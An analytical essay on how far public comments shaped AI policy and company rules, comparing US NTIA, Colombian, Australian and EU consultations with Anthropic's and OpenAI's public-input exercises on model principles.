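In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared one consultation each in the United States, Colombia and Australia and concluded that officials were not really listening. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, ran the American consultation, on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table also includes NTIA's earlier consultation on AI accountability, which Aaronson and Moreno did not study.

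| Consultation | What commenters saw | Time to reply | Responses | What the government published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI accountability, 2023 | Background and 34 questions | About two months | Over 1,440 | A report that cites commenters at length |
| US, open weights, 2024 | Background and 52 questions | About five weeks | 332 | A report that quotes commenters in its endnotes |
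| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | A draft roadmap, hard to find | Nine days | 73 | The final roadmap, with no changes marked |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | A discussion paper and supporting documents | About nine weeks | 510, plus public meetings | An interim response that links concerns to measures |

Colombia was the only one of the three countries that showed commenters a draft of the text it meant to adopt, which should have made their influence easy to trace. But the science ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the invitation, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Academics sent 42 of the 73 replies. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed and wrote that citizens' feedback had improved it.

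When Moreno asked for details in 2025, the ministry replied that its technical staff had analysed the comments carefully and included the relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the structure and content of the draft and did not highlight any changes. This does not prove that the ministry ignored every comment, since it may have made small changes without marking them, but it could easily have listed any changes it made.

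Australia did much better. Its industry department published 447 of the 510 submissions, of which 161 came from individuals and 106 from firms. It also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, with about 550 participants in all. People may have been keener to respond because the consultation overlapped with the report of a public inquiry into Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully used automated methods to reclaim welfare payments.

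In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim response that matched public concerns to planned measures. Many submissions had asked for specialised oversight of AI. The government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards and promised to explore a permanent one. It also responded to suggestions in particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual.

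Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave Australia the same rating for public participation as the other two countries, and wrote that none of the three had really used the comments to change policy. That seems too harsh on Australia, which identified a request, a measure and the connection between them. This doesn't fully establish that the comments had influence, because the government might have set up an expert group anyway. The concession also committed the government to little, since the group could only advise and stopped work in September 2024.

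Aaronson and Moreno's criticism of how the governments sought commenters is stronger than their complaint about turnout. NTIA announced its open-weights consultation mainly through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks, so it mostly heard from people who already followed AI policy or had a direct stake in it. The study also complains that less than 1 per cent of each country's population replied, but 1 per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and few of them would have had anything new to add.

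### Does citing a comment show influence?

NTIA's two consultations are worth comparing because the agency handled the replies differently. In April 2023 it asked how to hold companies accountable for the risks of their AI systems. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), staff read all of the more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or their representatives. Industry sent nearly half of those from organisations.

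NTIA published its final report in March 2024. One chapter, *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), covers the positions that many commenters shared and notes that most of them agree with the report's recommendations. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) cites both sides of the most contested question, whether to require audits or testing. The trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits, and Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary commitments. NTIA's own view was that companies should use both internal and independent evaluations and that the law might have to require some of them. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported the recommendation for independent evaluations as one of the main results.

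It is unclear whether the comments produced the recommendation. NTIA was already interested in audits when it requested comments, because it asked which policies would support the development of AI audits. It also published no draft that would show whether its view changed. With more than 1,400 comments to choose from, officials could have found a quotation to support almost any conclusion they had already reached.

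A citation is better evidence of influence when the report adopts the commenter's argument. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) has a few examples. BSA, a software industry group, had warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. NTIA accepted that pressure to publish might be counterproductive, and gave this as one consideration in its discussion of self-assessment. It also cited the engineers' association IEEE, which called it a conflict of interest for developers to certify their own software. These arguments were not new, so NTIA might have thought of them without the comments, but a reader can trace them from the comments to the report.

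The citations also show whose arguments NTIA found useful. Individuals sent about 87 per cent of the comments, yet all the comments cited in the two chapters on evaluations came from organisations. This is consistent with the research on federal rules, where detailed comments from organisations had more influence than letters from the public. Individuals may have had more influence on other chapters, or drawn attention to harms without being cited.

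#### The open-weights report

Biden ordered NTIA's second consultation in October 2023, and NTIA (2024) said it would use the responses to write a report to the President on the risks and benefits of open weights. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 comments after removing duplicates. Of these, 241 came from individuals, a third of whom were anonymous. Most people answered only one or two of the 52 questions, and some seemed confused by them.

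Aaronson complained mainly that NTIA did not respond to what it heard and, incorrectly, that its final report included no details about the public response. The endnotes of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quote dozens of passages from named commenters. One endnote quotes eight of them, including Google, Intel and the lawyer Michael Weinberg, on why openness is a matter of degree. Another quotes OpenAI, which wrote that it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using its models and that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

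A narrower version of the complaint is justified. The report gives the number of comments but does not break them down by sender or position, and it does not identify anything NTIA changed because of them. NTIA wrote that the report was based "in large part" on the comments and on its other outreach, which included two public events. To check that, a reader has to work backwards from the endnotes. Aaronson tried to interview NTIA's staff about it, but the agency cancelled the meeting.

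The report's focus on marginal risk is the best candidate for a real effect of the comments. Marginal risk is the extra danger from an open-weight model compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. At least seven commenters urged NTIA to focus on it, and the report is built around it. On March 21, 2024, six days before comments closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, described the importance of marginal risk as something "we have already learned". Aaronson quotes this speech, yet she and Moreno later wrote that Davidson had not discussed what the agency heard.

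Even here, the evidence that comments influenced the report is not conclusive. Researchers had already made the same argument in published papers, and NTIA itself had asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones. The comments may have persuaded officials, or only reassured them that a framework they already liked had wide support. The report also concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions, which suited the many commenters who favoured open models. This is weak evidence of influence too, because an agency could reach the same conclusion from the technical literature.

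The accountability report cites comments more openly, but the open-weights report contains an idea that is easier to trace to the comments. NTIA could only advise in either case, so the commenters who asked for mandatory audits in 2023 may have influenced a report but not the law.

### The European code

The drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is better documented. The European Commission's AI Office received nearly 430 submissions to an opening consultation in summer 2024. Almost 1,000 participants then joined the drafting, in four working groups chaired by independent experts. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025, about two months late.

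All participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend working-group meetings. The developers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers could talk to the chairs directly, while civil society groups mostly had to post questions in an app and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

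The AI Office had announced the workshops at the start and promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Act also distinguishes between the two groups, letting the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". There is a practical reason for this, since developers know which tests they can run and the Code would achieve little if none of them signed it. But a developer can use the same meeting to explain a technical problem and to ask for a weaker rule, and participants who only receive the minutes afterwards cannot respond during the meeting.

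One change shows how hard it is to assign credit even with three drafts to compare. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. Civil society groups protested. The final Code kept four compulsory subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
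- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over a model;
- harmful manipulation.

It also told developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they looked for others.

The text therefore moved towards what developers wanted and then part of the way back. This is consistent with both sides having some influence and developers having more. But the chairs may have had their own reason for the first change, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. The drafts did not link each change to the comments behind it, so outsiders have to guess why the text changed.

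### What developers have asked the public

For a long time, developers rarely consulted the public in ways that affected decisions. Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts for *Going Public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees thought participation was worthwhile but described it as expensive and scattered across teams, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. The researchers concluded that participation gave the people consulted no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

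Aaronson describes a larger experiment from December 2022, in which Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment on social media. Participants read arguments for and against 56 proposals, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A similar group answered the same questionnaires without the discussions. Comparing the two groups is a good way to measure whether discussion changes people's opinions, but it cannot show whether those opinions changed Meta's decisions.

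In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training Claude. Anthropic trained one model on the public's version and another on its own. The organisers reported that the public's model was less biased and just as capable at core tasks. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

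#### OpenAI's Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI tried to build public input into its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which the company said informed some changes to the version it published that February. OpenAI ran a fuller exercise in August, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the method in detail.

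OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its reasoning models rank the same responses according to the document. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, the model and the participants put about five of the six possible pairs in the same order, compared with three expected by chance. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

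The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the responses, so participants could not object to rules that the prompts did not cover. The company also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec.

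OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted amendments and tested which brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed what the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method would be too slow for a much larger group.

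The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy and practical limits. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had warned that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules. The consultancy OwnYourAI lists three of the outcomes in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025):

| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
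|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted, with wording that covers any political topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | More of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission, which OpenAI already favoured in principle | Postponed until it had done more work on safeguards |

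The change OpenAI adopted is a clarification. The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them, and the new wording keeps that condition. OpenAI rejected or deferred the two requests that would have changed what the models do. It had reasonable grounds, since participants judged single responses and did not have to consider the effects of tailored propaganda reaching millions of people. Still, the outcome fits a pattern researchers found in federal rulemaking, where requests to clarify a rule succeed more often than requests to change it.

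In other respects this was one of the better exercises. OpenAI recruited the participants, so no campaign group could flood it with identical letters. It published their responses for other researchers to analyse and gave reasons for its refusals. However, it never asked the participants whether the proposed changes were what they had meant. This was the biggest omission, and OpenAI lists it among the study's limitations. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

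### Comments on a particular audit

None of these exercises asked the public about an audit's findings. No AI regime appears to invite comments on a particular audit before someone acts on it. The closest existing model is still the comment period in college accreditation. Participants in OpenAI's exercise could influence how a model talks about politics, but nobody asked them whether the model was monitored well enough to be released.

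Auditors could also examine how a company consults the public. NTIA suggests that an AI audit cover whether the company has adequate controls to seek and use the views of workers, consumers and communities. An auditor with access to internal drafts could check whether public input changed a decision, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, considered the public's preferences alongside changes to its products and models that were already under way. If a draft from before the survey already contained the new wording on political content, the participants agreed with the change but did not cause it.
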